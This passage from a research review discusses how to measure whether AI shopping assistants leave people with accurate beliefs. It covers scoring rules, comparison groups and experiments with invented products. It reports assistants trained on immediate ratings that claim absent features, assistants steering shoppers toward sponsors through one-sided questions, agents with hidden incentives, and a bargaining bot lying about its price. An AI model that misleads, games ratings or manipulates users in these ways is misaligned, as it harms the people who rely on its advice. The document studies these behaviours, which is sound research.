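### Choosing a comparison group

An assistant's effect on accuracy depends on what people would have believed without it. If 80% of shoppers know after a conversation that the warranty excludes the battery, a comparison group with no assistant and no other source shows how much better that is than guessing. When the product is invented, this group is easy to outperform because its members can only guess.

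A group that uses a search engine is a more realistic comparison, since most people without an assistant would look the product up. But if the product is invented, the researcher has to write the web pages, and can unintentionally favor search by making them clear and complete, or favor the assistant by burying the warranty terms in a manual. It helps to model the pages on those of real products.

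The group that reads the plain fact sheet shows what people take in when they are given all the facts. People who use an assistant may do worse than this group because the assistant leaves facts out or words them badly, or they may do better because a shopper can ask about the one fact that matters and skip the rest. Of the three comparisons, the one between the assistant and the fact sheet is the most informative for a developer, who already knows that people do better with an assistant than with no help.

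Researchers can also adapt Russo and colleagues' use of corrected ads by comparing people's beliefs after they read versions of a conversation that differ only in the misleading sentence. This isolates the effect of a phrase such as "up to 40 minutes". For a fair comparison, both versions need to look equally natural. Russo and colleagues made similar alterations to the original ads because their corrections left visible signs of cutting and pasting. The method is harder to apply to a live conversation, where a changed answer leads the shopper to ask a different question next. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone a finished transcript, but then participants don't choose the questions.

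The choice of comparison group can reverse a study's conclusion. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing whether AI fact-checking tools make people better at judging claims on their own. One group practices with the AI, a second practices without it, and a third does something unrelated. The first group could easily end up judging claims better than the third but worse than the second. A study with only one of these comparison groups would then report a benefit or a harm, depending on which one it included.

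Researchers in FTC cases use control groups and also control questions, which ask about a claim that the ad didn't make but that people might associate with the product. Anyone who says the ad made that claim is guessing or agreeing out of habit. Suppose 45% of shoppers who consulted an AI assistant say it promised that the battery was covered, and 15% say it promised a five-year filter guarantee, which it never mentioned. If the two claims are equally plausible, the researcher can attribute about 30 percentage points to the conversation.

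### When to ask, and whether to pay

Researchers who test ads sometimes question people immediately after they see an ad and sometimes wait one to three days. People give fuller answers when asked immediately, but asking later shows what they still believe when they need the information. For shopping, the natural delay is the time between the advice and the purchase, which might be a minute for a phone case and a week for a vacuum cleaner.

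Results can also depend on whether people can still see the text when they answer. In *The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults* (1987), misleading ads fooled younger adults less than older ones when participants had the ads in front of them. In an earlier experiment, in which participants answered from memory, the age groups did not differ. A researcher who ran only the memory test might have missed young people's advantage in spotting misleading wording. Users of an assistant can often scroll back up, so a test that hides the conversation may underestimate how accurate their beliefs are when they buy something right away.

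Trattner separates two effects that are easy to confuse. "Tool-removal cost" is how much worse people do when they lose access to the AI, tested on the spot. If they judge 85% of claims correctly with it and 60% without it, the cost is 25 points. That doesn't show that the AI has harmed their skills, because they might have scored 60% before they ever used it. The "epistemic transfer effect" measures lasting change:

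Transfer effect = average later score after practice with the AI − average later score after the comparison activity

Both groups take the later test without AI, and the claims must be new to them so that they can't answer from memory. Questions about new products test whether the assistant has made someone a better shopper, but a researcher who wants to know whether a shopper still believes the right things about the Brindle should ask about the same facts again. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims better with an AI's help, but the judgments they made before getting that help showed no detectable improvement. An immediate test alone would have overstated how much people learned from the AI, although the study had no group without AI for comparison.

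Taking a test is practice, so people who answer questions on the first day may do better on a delayed test a week later than they would have otherwise. Testing a separate group only at the end avoids this. Some participants also never return for the delayed test, and if the confused ones are more likely to drop out, the remaining scores will overstate how well informed the full group is.

Payment for correct answers gives people a reason to think before they answer, but its effect depends on when they hear about it. If researchers announce a bonus before the conversation, participants will read more carefully than they would at home. If they announce it afterwards, the bonus can only affect how carefully people report what they already believe. Russo and colleagues asked a simple question right after each ad and paid ten cents for each correct answer, to make sure people had read the whole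 ad. Their results therefore describe attentive readers, and the average magazine reader may have taken in less of both the false claims and the corrections.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked participants to spot which of three game-show contestants was telling the truth. Participants could switch to the guess of an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They were also asked how good they thought the AI was, sometimes for money and sometimes not, and at different points in the experiment. The researchers concluded from the evidence as a whole that people relied too much on the weak AI because they expected it to be better than it was. Varying payment and timing guards against a result that appears only when people are paid, or only when they answer after seeing the AI's guesses. The study would be worth repeating with beliefs about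 products, since people may take more care over questions about their own money than over questions about a game show.

### Scoring the vacuum cleaner shoppers

Two shoppers have asked an assistant about the Brindle. The researcher gives them five statements and asks how likely each is to be true. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the probability given and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), and the Brier score is the average penalty.

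| Statement | Truth | Shopper A | Penalty | Shopper B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brindle will clean the flat on one charge | False | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The warranty covers the battery | False | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| It is lighter than the Calder | False | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The filter is washable | True | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| It costs $40 less than the Calder | True | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
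| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.319** | | **0.078** |

Answering 0.5 to everything would have scored 0.25, which is better than shopper A's score. Shopper A knew more than shopper B about the filter and the price, but this improved A's score only a little. About half of A's total penalty comes from being 90% sure that the machine would clean the flat. If A had answered 0.5 on that, A's score would have been 0.207, better than answering 0.5 throughout.

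The penalty is squared so that people do best by reporting what they really think. Suppose a shopper believes that a statement has probability p of being true and reports r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the statement is true and r² if it's false, so the shopper expects:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

When the penalty is the squared gap between the reported probability r and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), someone who believes the claim with probability p expects a penalty of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r equals p. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so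 anyone who leaned either way would do best to claim certainty.

If researchers paid people according to the score, a cautious person might still report a probability closer to 0.5 than they believe, to avoid a low payment. Kovach and colleagues used a version of the rule in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who is 70% sure would win 79% of the time by reporting 0.7, 75% by reporting 0.5 and 70% by reporting 1. Anyone who wants the prize should therefore report honestly, however they feel about risk. This assumes that they understand the rule, or at least believe a researcher who tells them that honest reporting gives them the best chance of winning.

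A low Brier score requires both knowledge and well-judged confidence. To separate them, the researcher groups together all answers with the same stated probability r and finds the share o of those statements that are true. The algebra is the same as before:

Brier score = average of (r − o)² + average of o(1 − o)

The (r − o)² term is the calibration error, which is zero for someone who is perfectly calibrated. The o(1 − o) term measures how well the answers sort true statements from false ones, and is zero if they sort them perfectly. Here are four people who each judge 100 statements, half of them true:

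| Answers | Calibration error | Sorting error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 0, on the right side 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, on the right side 80% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, always on the right side | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If half the statements in a test are true, a person who assigns each one a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but shows no knowledge of the topic. A person whose answers are always on the correct side of 0.5 but slightly underconfident is less well calibrated, yet far better informed. An assistant that taught people no facts but made them appropriately less confident would improve their calibration. That improvement has some value, but readers of a study that reported only calibration could mistake it for learning about the topic.

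The split needs many answers, so researchers can't use it to grade shopper A on five statements. They can pool the answers of a few hundred shoppers, but pooling may hide errors that cancel out. If half the shoppers are overconfident and half underconfident, the group can look well calibrated.

### Tracing false beliefs to their source

A score shows how wrong people are, but a developer also needs to know why. For that, someone has to go through each conversation and record whether the assistant stated the fact correctly, stated it wrongly or never mentioned it. Suppose a researcher does this for the battery warranty, with these results:

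| What the assistant told the shopper | Share of conversations | Shoppers who end up wrong | False beliefs, as a share of all shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty covers the battery (false) | 10% | 60% believe it | 6% |
| Nothing about the battery | 40% | 30% guess wrong | 12% |
| The warranty excludes the battery (true) | 50% | 4% misremember | 2% |
| **All conversations** | 100% | | **20%** |

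False claims are the most harmful per conversation, but the assistant's silence accounts for 60% of the false beliefs because it is much more common. If the developer replaced every false claim with the true one, the share of misinformed shoppers would fall from 20% to 14.4%. If the assistant instead stated the truth wherever it had been silent, but made false claims as often as before, the share would fall to 9.6%. A test that checks only the accuracy of the assistant's statements would lead the developer to start with the less effective fix.

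Whether silence counts as the assistant's fault depends on the comparison group. If 30% of people who have never used the assistant also guess wrong, then silence has done no harm compared with not using it, and the assistant has reduced false beliefs by a third. But only 4% of people who always hear the truth are wrong. Compared with that group, the assistant leaves 16 percentage points more shoppers misinformed, with 10.4 points due to silence and 5.6 to false claims. Similarly, the original granola ad looked harmless compared with no ad, but misleading compared with an ad without the word "wholesome".

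Failing to mention an important exclusion can also leave shoppers worse informed than if they had never consulted the assistant, because they may assume it would have told them. The researcher would see this if more people guessed wrong after such a conversation than without one. In the US, the FTC's policy statement on deception allows the agency to presume, in some circumstances, that an omission will give consumers false beliefs, while in others it may require evidence about what consumers expect. An assistant can't mention every fact, and a shopper who asked only about the filter has less reason to feel misled than one who asked about the warranty.

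The categories in the table are also imprecise. Some of the shoppers who heard the false claim would have guessed wrong without it. Some of those who "misremember" may instead have misread the answer. Asking what the AI's position was, as Wu and colleagues did, can distinguish misreading from misremembering.

### What can go wrong

Participants can't already know about an invented product, but they can guess facts about it from similar products. A shopper who has owned three cordless vacuum cleaners will correctly guess that the Brindle's battery doesn't last long on full power, without learning this from the assistant. Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the groups. Inventing some facts that people wouldn't expect also helps distinguish good advice from good guesses. During a remote test, participants might look things up or ask another chatbot. Trattner recommends stating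 which resources people are allowed to use and checking, as far as possible, whether they used only those.

Questions can create the beliefs they are supposed to measure. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that when an ad only hints at a false claim, people with little interest in the product may not draw the false conclusion until a researcher asks about it. It then looks as if the ad deceived them. Questions can also make an ad seem less misleading than it was. Russo and colleagues give the example of a lottery ad about the joys of having a million dollars. Most people who are asked about their chances of winning will correctly answer that they are small, but the question has prompted them to think about the odds, which they might not have done when buying a ticket.

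Even a careful question about the Brindle gives participants some information. Asking how long it runs "on full power" reveals that it has more than one setting, but leaving the phrase out makes the question ambiguous. A sensible order is to ask first whether the machine would clean the flat on one charge, which is what the shopper needs to know, and then how many minutes it runs on each setting. Researchers can also give each participant a random selection of the questions, so that one question doesn't help everyone answer another.

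Participants may also try to please the researcher. If they realize that a study is about misleading advice, they may report more doubt than they feel. If they think it tests how well they listened, they may repeat the assistant's claims without believing them. Russo and colleagues mixed in unrelated ads so that participants wouldn't suspect that the test ads had been chosen to mislead. A study of assistants can similarly include conversations without errors. Paying participants for accuracy may also discourage them from repeating claims they doubt, since they could lose money by doing so.

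The hardest problem to fix is that the researcher decides which facts count. Dropping the statement about cleaning the flat improves shopper A's Brier score from 0.319 to 0.196. A researcher can make an assistant look good by asking about filters and prices, or bad by asking about exclusions in the small print. A test full of trick questions will make almost anyone seem overconfident. Kovach and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both registered their plans before collecting data, which prevents researchers from picking favorable questions afterwards but not from picking them at the start.

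Advertising law handles this with a test of whether a fact is "material", meaning likely to affect what people buy. In Stouffer's own survey, 68% of participants said that sodium mattered to them when choosing frozen meals, so the judge had good reason to treat the low-sodium claim as important. But he found it immaterial that the ads hadn't made clear that a gram is 1,000 milligrams, because most consumers didn't know how much sodium they should eat in a day and would have had little use for the number. Researchers studying assistants could similarly ask a separate group of shoppers which facts would change their choice, then test only those facts or give them more weight. Even then, the results of different studies may be hard to compare. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues pointed out in *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication*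 (2022) that there were no standards for assessing how well consumers detect and reject misleading health information. Without such standards, one study may find a higher rate of false belief than another, say 20% rather than 10%, because its questions were harder.

### Using simulated listeners

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the listener. Abdulhai and colleagues proposed one such measure, "belief misalignment", in 2025. The basic idea is to give the model a conversation, ask it what someone in the listener's position would now believe, and compare the answer with the facts. For example, if a warranty doesn't cover the battery and a simulated shopper goes from 50% to 90% sure that it does, the gap between belief and truth has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conversation was misleading on that point.

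A simulated listener can replace much of the preliminary work. A developer can run thousands of conversations through it overnight and pick out the ones that need a closer look. Unlike a fact-checker who checks an answer claim by claim, the simulated listener can detect an answer that is accurate but misleading, such as "up to 40 minutes". The developer can also test a corrected version by deleting one sentence, running the conversation again and seeing whether the listener's belief changes. Testing with human participants would require a new group each time.

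A simulated listener is less useful for estimating how many people an assistant misinforms. Real people skim, forget and misread, as Wu and colleagues' participants did when they mistook which side the AI was on. They also start with false beliefs. Without seeing an ad, 87% of people made a mistake about the nutritional content of granola bars. A model that learned this content in training may not make that mistake, and a test that relied on the model would then miss the harm done by the word "wholesome". This difference matters most when the assistant is silent on a point, because the outcome then depends entirely on what the listener already assumes.

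Before relying on a model to simulate listeners, researchers should give people and the model the same sample of conversations and the same questions. If the model ranks the assistants in the same order as people do, it may be good enough for choosing between them, even if its percentages of correct answers are off. To estimate the percentages for people, it would also have to make similar mistakes about the same facts. Researchers would need to repeat the check whenever the assistant or the simulated listener changes. This is especially important if a developer starts training an assistant to score well with the simulated listener, because the assistant could learn phrasing that the model interprets correctly but people misunderstand.

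## Experiments with invented products

Inventing a product is the surest way for researchers to know the facts about it. Researchers tested online shopping tools with invented products long before chatbots could give advice, and they now test AI assistants the same way. Most of these experiments record what people choose, and very few ask them what they believe.

### Why researchers make products up

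If a product is invented, neither the participants nor the assistant can already know about it. A language model may have seen thousands of reviews of a real phone during training, so its answers could come from those instead of from the researcher's fact sheet. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared the choices of 501 people with those of language models set up to imitate them. It used new descriptions of a printer, a television and a phone plan, which could not have been in the models' training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of how language models recommend brands, also checked that the models didn't recognize its fictional brand names.

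An invented product has a complete ground truth. With real products, sellers disagree about prices, manufacturers revise specifications, and reviewers measure different battery lives for the same phone. With the Brindle, the invented vacuum cleaner, the researcher can mark every statement as true or false and see what the assistant left out. But the fact sheet has to cover what people will ask. If a shopper asks how loud the Brindle is and the sheet doesn't include its noise level, the only correct answer is that the information isn't available.

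The researcher can also change one fact about an invented product and keep the rest the same, which isn't possible with a real vacuum cleaner. Suppose half of the shoppers ask about a Brindle that runs for 12 minutes on full power, and the other half ask about a version that runs for 35. Afterwards, 70% of the 12-minute group and 75% of the 35-minute group believe that, on one charge, it can clean a flat that takes 20 minutes. The two groups' beliefs barely differ, so the assistant is conveying almost nothing about run time. A researcher who had tested only the 35-minute version would have seen 75% of people answer correctly and concluded that the assistant was doing well.

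### Choices that are wrong for everyone

Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two shopping aids in a simulated online store stocked with made-up product models. The first, a recommendation agent, asked shoppers how much each attribute mattered to them and what minimum they would accept, then produced a personalized list. The second, a comparison matrix, was a table of products that shoppers could sort by any attribute.

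To judge decisions without knowing people's tastes, the researchers counted how often shoppers chose "dominated" options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, a third vacuum cleaner, the Marlow, would be dominated if it were identical to the Brindle but cost $20 more. Nobody would have a reason to buy it, whatever their tastes, so choosing it would be a mistake.

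The recommendation agent reduced shoppers' search effort and improved their decisions. With it, shoppers seriously considered fewer but better products. The comparison matrix also led to shorter and better shortlists, though it improved only some measures of decision quality. Neither aid wrote sentences about the products, so neither could mislead people the way a chatbot can.

Counting dominated choices misses many mistakes. The shopper whose flat takes 20 minutes to clean should buy the Calder, which runs for 30 minutes on full power, but the Brindle is $40 cheaper, so neither dominates the other and buying the Brindle would count as a good decision. And when someone buys the Marlow, the choice alone doesn't show whether they misread its price, never saw the Brindle or wrongly thought the Marlow ran for longer.

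Adding a dominated option can also change what people choose among the others. The Marlow makes the Brindle look like a bargain, so more people buy the Brindle. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) suggests that the effect depends on how researchers describe the products. In one replication, it appeared when the descriptions included a numerical quality score and disappeared when they used only words. People may therefore choose differently when they read a table of invented specifications than when they hear about the same products in a conversation.

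In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered a plan for 200 people to make 20 choices each between two simple lotteries, one of which dominates the other. In half of the choices, a marketing technique promotes the worse lottery, such as a highlighted badge or a box that is already ticked. One lottery pays real money, up to $2.60, and AI models are given the same choices for comparison. The April 2026 registration contains no results. Participants see the lotteries directly, with no assistant to describe them, so the experiment can show how presentation affects choices but not whether advice misinforms people.

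### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues, who distinguished the value a user expects from the value seen in hindsight, built the most developed test of AI advice about invented products. Their simulated marketplace has ten product categories, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product has eight features, such as a television's resolution, refresh rate and screen size. Each feature can be good, bad or unspecified, so every product has 3^8 = 6,561 possible versions.

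In each scenario, the shopper buys one of three options or nothing. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see a table of all the features, so the shopper has to ask it about them. The decision's score, called its true utility, is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable option and, for a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

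Televisions in the marketplace cost between $900 and $1,900, so overpaying can't lower a shopper's score by much more than half a point. Buying an unsuitable television when a suitable one is available can lower it by two points. The score therefore depends mostly on whether people buy a television that fails their requirement.

Most of the work with this marketplace used simulated customers, but the researchers also recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They used ten scenarios, with 20 people in each. Half of the 20 consulted a version of the language model Llama-3-8b trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted a version trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Each person went through one scenario:

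1. The participant saw the three items without their features and received a requirement.
2. They could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or say they were ready to decide. The chatbot's replies had been generated in advance. A second round let them ask whatever they had skipped.
3. They bought one item or nothing, then gave the service a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5.
4. Buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. People who had bought nothing received no new information.
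5. Participants gave a second rating in light of this, the hindsight rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

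With 100 people per assistant, satisfaction ratings differed by only 0.05 between the two assistants. The standard error of that difference was about 0.14, so chance could easily explain it. The difference in true utility was 0.59, more than five times its standard error. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, higher satisfaction ratings went with higher true utility. The researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant.

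### What the purchases reveal about beliefs

Liang and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about the products, so readers have to infer their beliefs from what they bought. The closest the study came was asking participants to explain their rating in two sentences, which the researchers used to screen out careless participants.

That inference is fairly strong for the one feature that mattered. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that about half of the people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With the hindsight-trained assistant, the share was at most about 15%. Few people would knowingly buy a television without the one feature they had been told they needed, so most of these buyers probably had a false belief about that feature. Some may have gambled, since they were paid the same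 $1.10 whatever they bought.

Purchases reveal much less about people's other beliefs. A buyer who was right about the resolution could have been wrong about the other seven features. Someone who bought nothing may have realized that no option was suitable, or may have wrongly rejected a good one. People also don't always act on what they know. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) cites experiments with index funds in which making the fees easier to find did not always lead people to choose the funds with the lowest fees.

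One of the researchers' examples shows how a good outcome can conceal a false belief. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but a hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, and a real buyer who learned that the racks were adjustable would have had no reason to complain. Asking the customer which dishwashers had adjustable racks would have exposed the error.

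The study also covers fewer distinct conversations than one might expect from 200 participants, because the replies were generated in advance and everyone who asked the same assistant the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The very small p-values, such as 0.00000004 for true utility, were calculated as if every shopper were independent, so they overstate the certainty that new scenarios would give the same result. The hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across the ten scenarios, which is reassuring.

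Both assistants were also small models from 2024, which the researchers had trained further on a narrow shopping task. The experiment is good evidence that training on immediate ratings can make an assistant misinform people without lowering its ratings, but it can't be used to estimate how often today's much more capable assistants do this.

### How much a shopper should believe

The same marketplace can show how much evidence an assistant's claims provide. For *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The versions differed only in whether the cheapest item had the feature the customer asked about, lacked it, or came with no information about it. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had the feature, before and after training on immediate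 feedback.

| Truth about the feature | Claimed to be present, before training | Claimed to be present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that a television has 8K resolution, and the assistant says it does. Before training, the assistant was 87.5 ÷ 11.8 = 7.4 times as likely to say this when it was true as when it was false, so the shopper should be 88% sure. After training, the ratio is only 1.4, so the same claim should leave the shopper 59% sure.

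This calculation requires many pairs of products that differ in a single fact, which are easy to create in an invented shop but nearly impossible to find in a real one. It shows what a shopper should believe, but no shoppers took part. Someone who has been misled by chatbots before might discount the claim by about the right amount, while someone who takes it at face value would be far too confident. The researchers also found that the training did less damage to the model's answers to multiple-choice questions than to its claims to customers. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge of the catalog could therefore miss much of the problem.

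### Steering shoppers by asking questions

An assistant may also be able to steer a shopper without making any claims about a product. In September 2026, Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested this with simulated shoppers and no human participants. Each shopper chose between two products, each with a price and scores for three qualities. Li gave every shopper hidden weights for how much each quality mattered. An affordable product's utility was the weighted average of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a small penalty if it cost more than the other product.

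The assistant, a language model, asked the shopper one question about their preferences. A separate program saw the answer and recommended a product, without knowing which product had a sponsor. In one pair of headphones, B was much more comfortable than A, the two were equal on battery life, and A was much better on the remaining quality. If B's maker was the sponsor, the assistant could ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two very different shoppers would give the same honest answer:

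| Weight on the quality left out | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Answer | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The program recommended B to both, although A was the better choice for the shopper in the top row. Nobody said anything false, and the recommendation followed from the answer. Nothing in the conversation shows which shopper received bad advice. Li could tell only because the experiment had fixed the shoppers' preferences in advance.

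Li compared three sets of instructions in 40 cases. When Li told the assistant to ask a neutral question, the shopper ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should stay helpful changed none of the choices. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. The shopper's utility fell by an average of 0.055 compared with neutral questions, with no change in 28 cases and a loss of about 0.18 in the other 12.

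The explicit instruction had an effect, but the milder one had none. The experiment therefore shows that questions can steer a recommendation, but gives no reason to think that assistants do this whenever a platform has something to sell. Li's products also all followed one template, with each strong on one quality and weak on another. In real catalogs, omitting a single question might matter less, or shoppers might mention what they care about without being asked.

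A language model reviewed 20 of the steered conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, even though five of them reduced the shopper's utility by more than 0.05. When prompted separately about the questions, it did rate them as one-sided. Li also tested a safeguard that calculated the largest loss a recommendation could cause, given the shopper's answer, and added a neutral question if that loss was too large. This added a question in 60% of the steered cases, and the result was no better than starting with a neutral question.

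Li's simulated shoppers had no beliefs to measure, but a version with people is feasible. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment in which human participants chose between policy proposals based on preferences the researchers assigned them, such as liking one attribute, disliking another and feeling indifferent about a third. Participants made a choice before any persuasion began, and the researchers excluded those whose choice didn't fit their assigned preferences. A shopping experiment could do the same, then ask people after the conversation which product suits them better. That question would have a correct answer because the preferences were assigned. The exclusions would leave participants who are more careful than average and perhaps harder to steer.

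### Invented listings for real products

Researchers can also use real products and invent only the offers. *Pocket Expert or Placebo?* (DuBois and Guzman, 2026) describes a trial, registered in August 2026, to test whether AI assistants help people avoid scams when they buy used electronics. The trial uses a fictional retailer, ClaCo.com, which lists a Nintendo games console, a Lenovo laptop and a Dell monitor. For each product, the researchers wrote 128 versions of a listing with different combinations of warning signs, including a poor seller reputation, an implausible discount, pressure to act quickly and a request to pay outside the platform.

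About 100 shoppers each complete nine tasks, choosing one of five randomly drawn listings in each task. Half may consult any AI assistant they like, and the other half get no outside help. Ten hired scam experts complete 27 tasks each. The main analysis compares how strongly each warning sign deters each group. If an unsecured payment method lowered the chance of choosing a listing by 20 percentage points among experts, 5 points among unaided shoppers and 15 points among shoppers with an assistant, the assistant would have brought shoppers closer to expert judgment. The researchers planned to run the trial in the first week of September, and their registration, written beforehand, contains no results.

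The researchers know exactly which warning signs each listing contains, but no seller exists, so there is no fact about whether a listing is a scam. Shoppers' judgments therefore have to be compared with the opinions of ten experts, and a shopper who disagrees with the experts hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The trial also requires people to choose one of the five listings, although the best response to suspicious offers is often to buy none of them. If the 128 versions are every combination of seven yes-or-no warning signs, only one version has no warning signs, and it would appear in about 4% of tasks. In the other tasks, the best participants could do is choose the least suspicious offer. The planned outcomes include confidence in the decision but no question about which warning signs people noticed. If the assistant improves people's choices, it will be hard to tell whether they understood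 the risks or just followed its recommendation.

Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a field experiment on bargaining with AI help among buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. Real buyers have something to lose, but the researcher has much less control than with invented products over what is for sale and what sellers say about it.

### The missing quiz

No published study appears to have had people discuss an invented product with an AI assistant and then quizzed them on facts about it. Several recent studies come close, but each lacks the invented product, the facts or the quiz.

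The closest template is *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), which tested how well people understood a prediction model. Participants worked with the model's predictions and could get help understanding them from either a chatbot or a list of prepared questions and answers. The researchers then removed the help, so that they measured what participants had retained rather than what they could look up, and asked two sets of eight multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and how to recognize its errors. Replacing the model with a fact sheet for an invented vacuum cleaner would make this a test of whether people hold accurate beliefs about a product.

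Studies of shopping assistants tend to ask people about their experience rather than test whether their beliefs are accurate. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) tested four versions of a chatbot that recommended laptop features, such as the amount of memory. It showed participants no actual laptops, then asked them about their experience with the chatbot. A survey in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) asked shoppers whether they agreed that the assistant's responses "matched product information". This is a poor test of accuracy because a shopper who believes a false claim will usually agree.

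Measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation doesn't show whether their beliefs are accurate. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) had people rate a set of options, talk to an AI agent and rate the options again. Compared with a neutral agent, agents with a hidden incentive raised the ratings of the options they were promoting and lowered those of the best options. A person's rating could fall because they now believe something false about the option or because they care less about what it offers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking a factual question about the option.

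The gap is surprising because the quiz would be easy to add. The marketplace experiment took people about five minutes, and one question before the purchase ("Which of these televisions has 8K resolution?") would have measured the belief directly.

### What invented products leave out

An experiment with invented products can show cause and effect clearly, but it leaves out some of what protects and misleads real shoppers. The most serious omission is the chance to check a claim before buying. Liang and colleagues hid the resolution until after the purchase, though buyers can normally look it up beforehand. About half of the participants using the worse assistant bought something unsuitable, but many real shoppers would have caught the error on the product page. The result is more realistic for qualities that shoppers can't reliably find on any page, such as how well a battery holds up after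 a year.

Brands and reviews are missing too. They can protect people, since a shopper who knows that a brand's batteries fail early has a reason to doubt an assistant that praises them. They can also introduce errors that a test with only invented brands can't detect. *Incumbent Advantage* presented language models with ten identical products, one from a real brand and nine from fictional ones. The models tended to pick the real brand, but switched as soon as another product had a better rating, price or set of reviews.

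Participants usually have no money at stake. Someone imagining that they need an 8K television may read the chatbot's answer less carefully than someone about to spend $1,400. Salvi and colleagues made the decision more real by letting people keep the e-book they chose or swap it for a dollar. Researchers can't deliver invented products, but they can pay a bonus based on how well the choice meets the requirement. A bonus of $2 for the cheapest suitable option, $1 for buying nothing and $0 for an unsuitable purchase would give participants the same incentives as the true utility formula.

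The assistant also has an easier job than usual because the experimenter normally supplies the correct facts. The test therefore measures how faithfully the assistant passes them on, but not whether it can find them among outdated pages and conflicting reviews. An assistant that does well on such a test could still misinform people about real products. The market in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, where AI buyers choose subscriptions, similarly supplies correct total prices and leaves out the cost of verifying them.

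Leaving out brands and reviews affects some results more than others. If the same shoppers do better with one assistant than another in an invented shop, that assistant will probably also be better for real products, because users of both would have brands and reviews to consult. The size of the difference is less likely to be the same. If real shoppers catch most false claims about resolution but few misleading omissions, then an assistant that invents facts will compare less favorably with one that omits them in the experiment than it would with real products.

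Replacing the participants with language models takes an experiment even further from real conditions. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with people in ten scenarios. The simulation agreed with the majority of people about which of two stores was better in all ten, though with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 74%. The simulated customers also took the same actions as people 95% of the time. But *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulations with real purchases and found that the simulations understated how much real non-buyers resist. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on three topics before and after reading messages about them, and language models reproduced the changes in those views poorly.

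Simulations remain useful for testing the assistant's side of the conversation. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other over goods with fixed hidden values. One seller claimed that it couldn't accept less than $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its true minimum was $1.32. The researchers could identify this lie because they had set the minimum themselves. They also had a model rate how trusting each buyer was, from 0 to 4. Because the buyers were language models, this rating doesn't measure how many people would have believed the seller.

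## Experiments with real products and checkable answers

Researchers can also ensure that a choice between real products has a correct answer by giving participants a rule, such as picking the car with more cargo space relative to its length. Anyone with the specifications can then work out which car is right.

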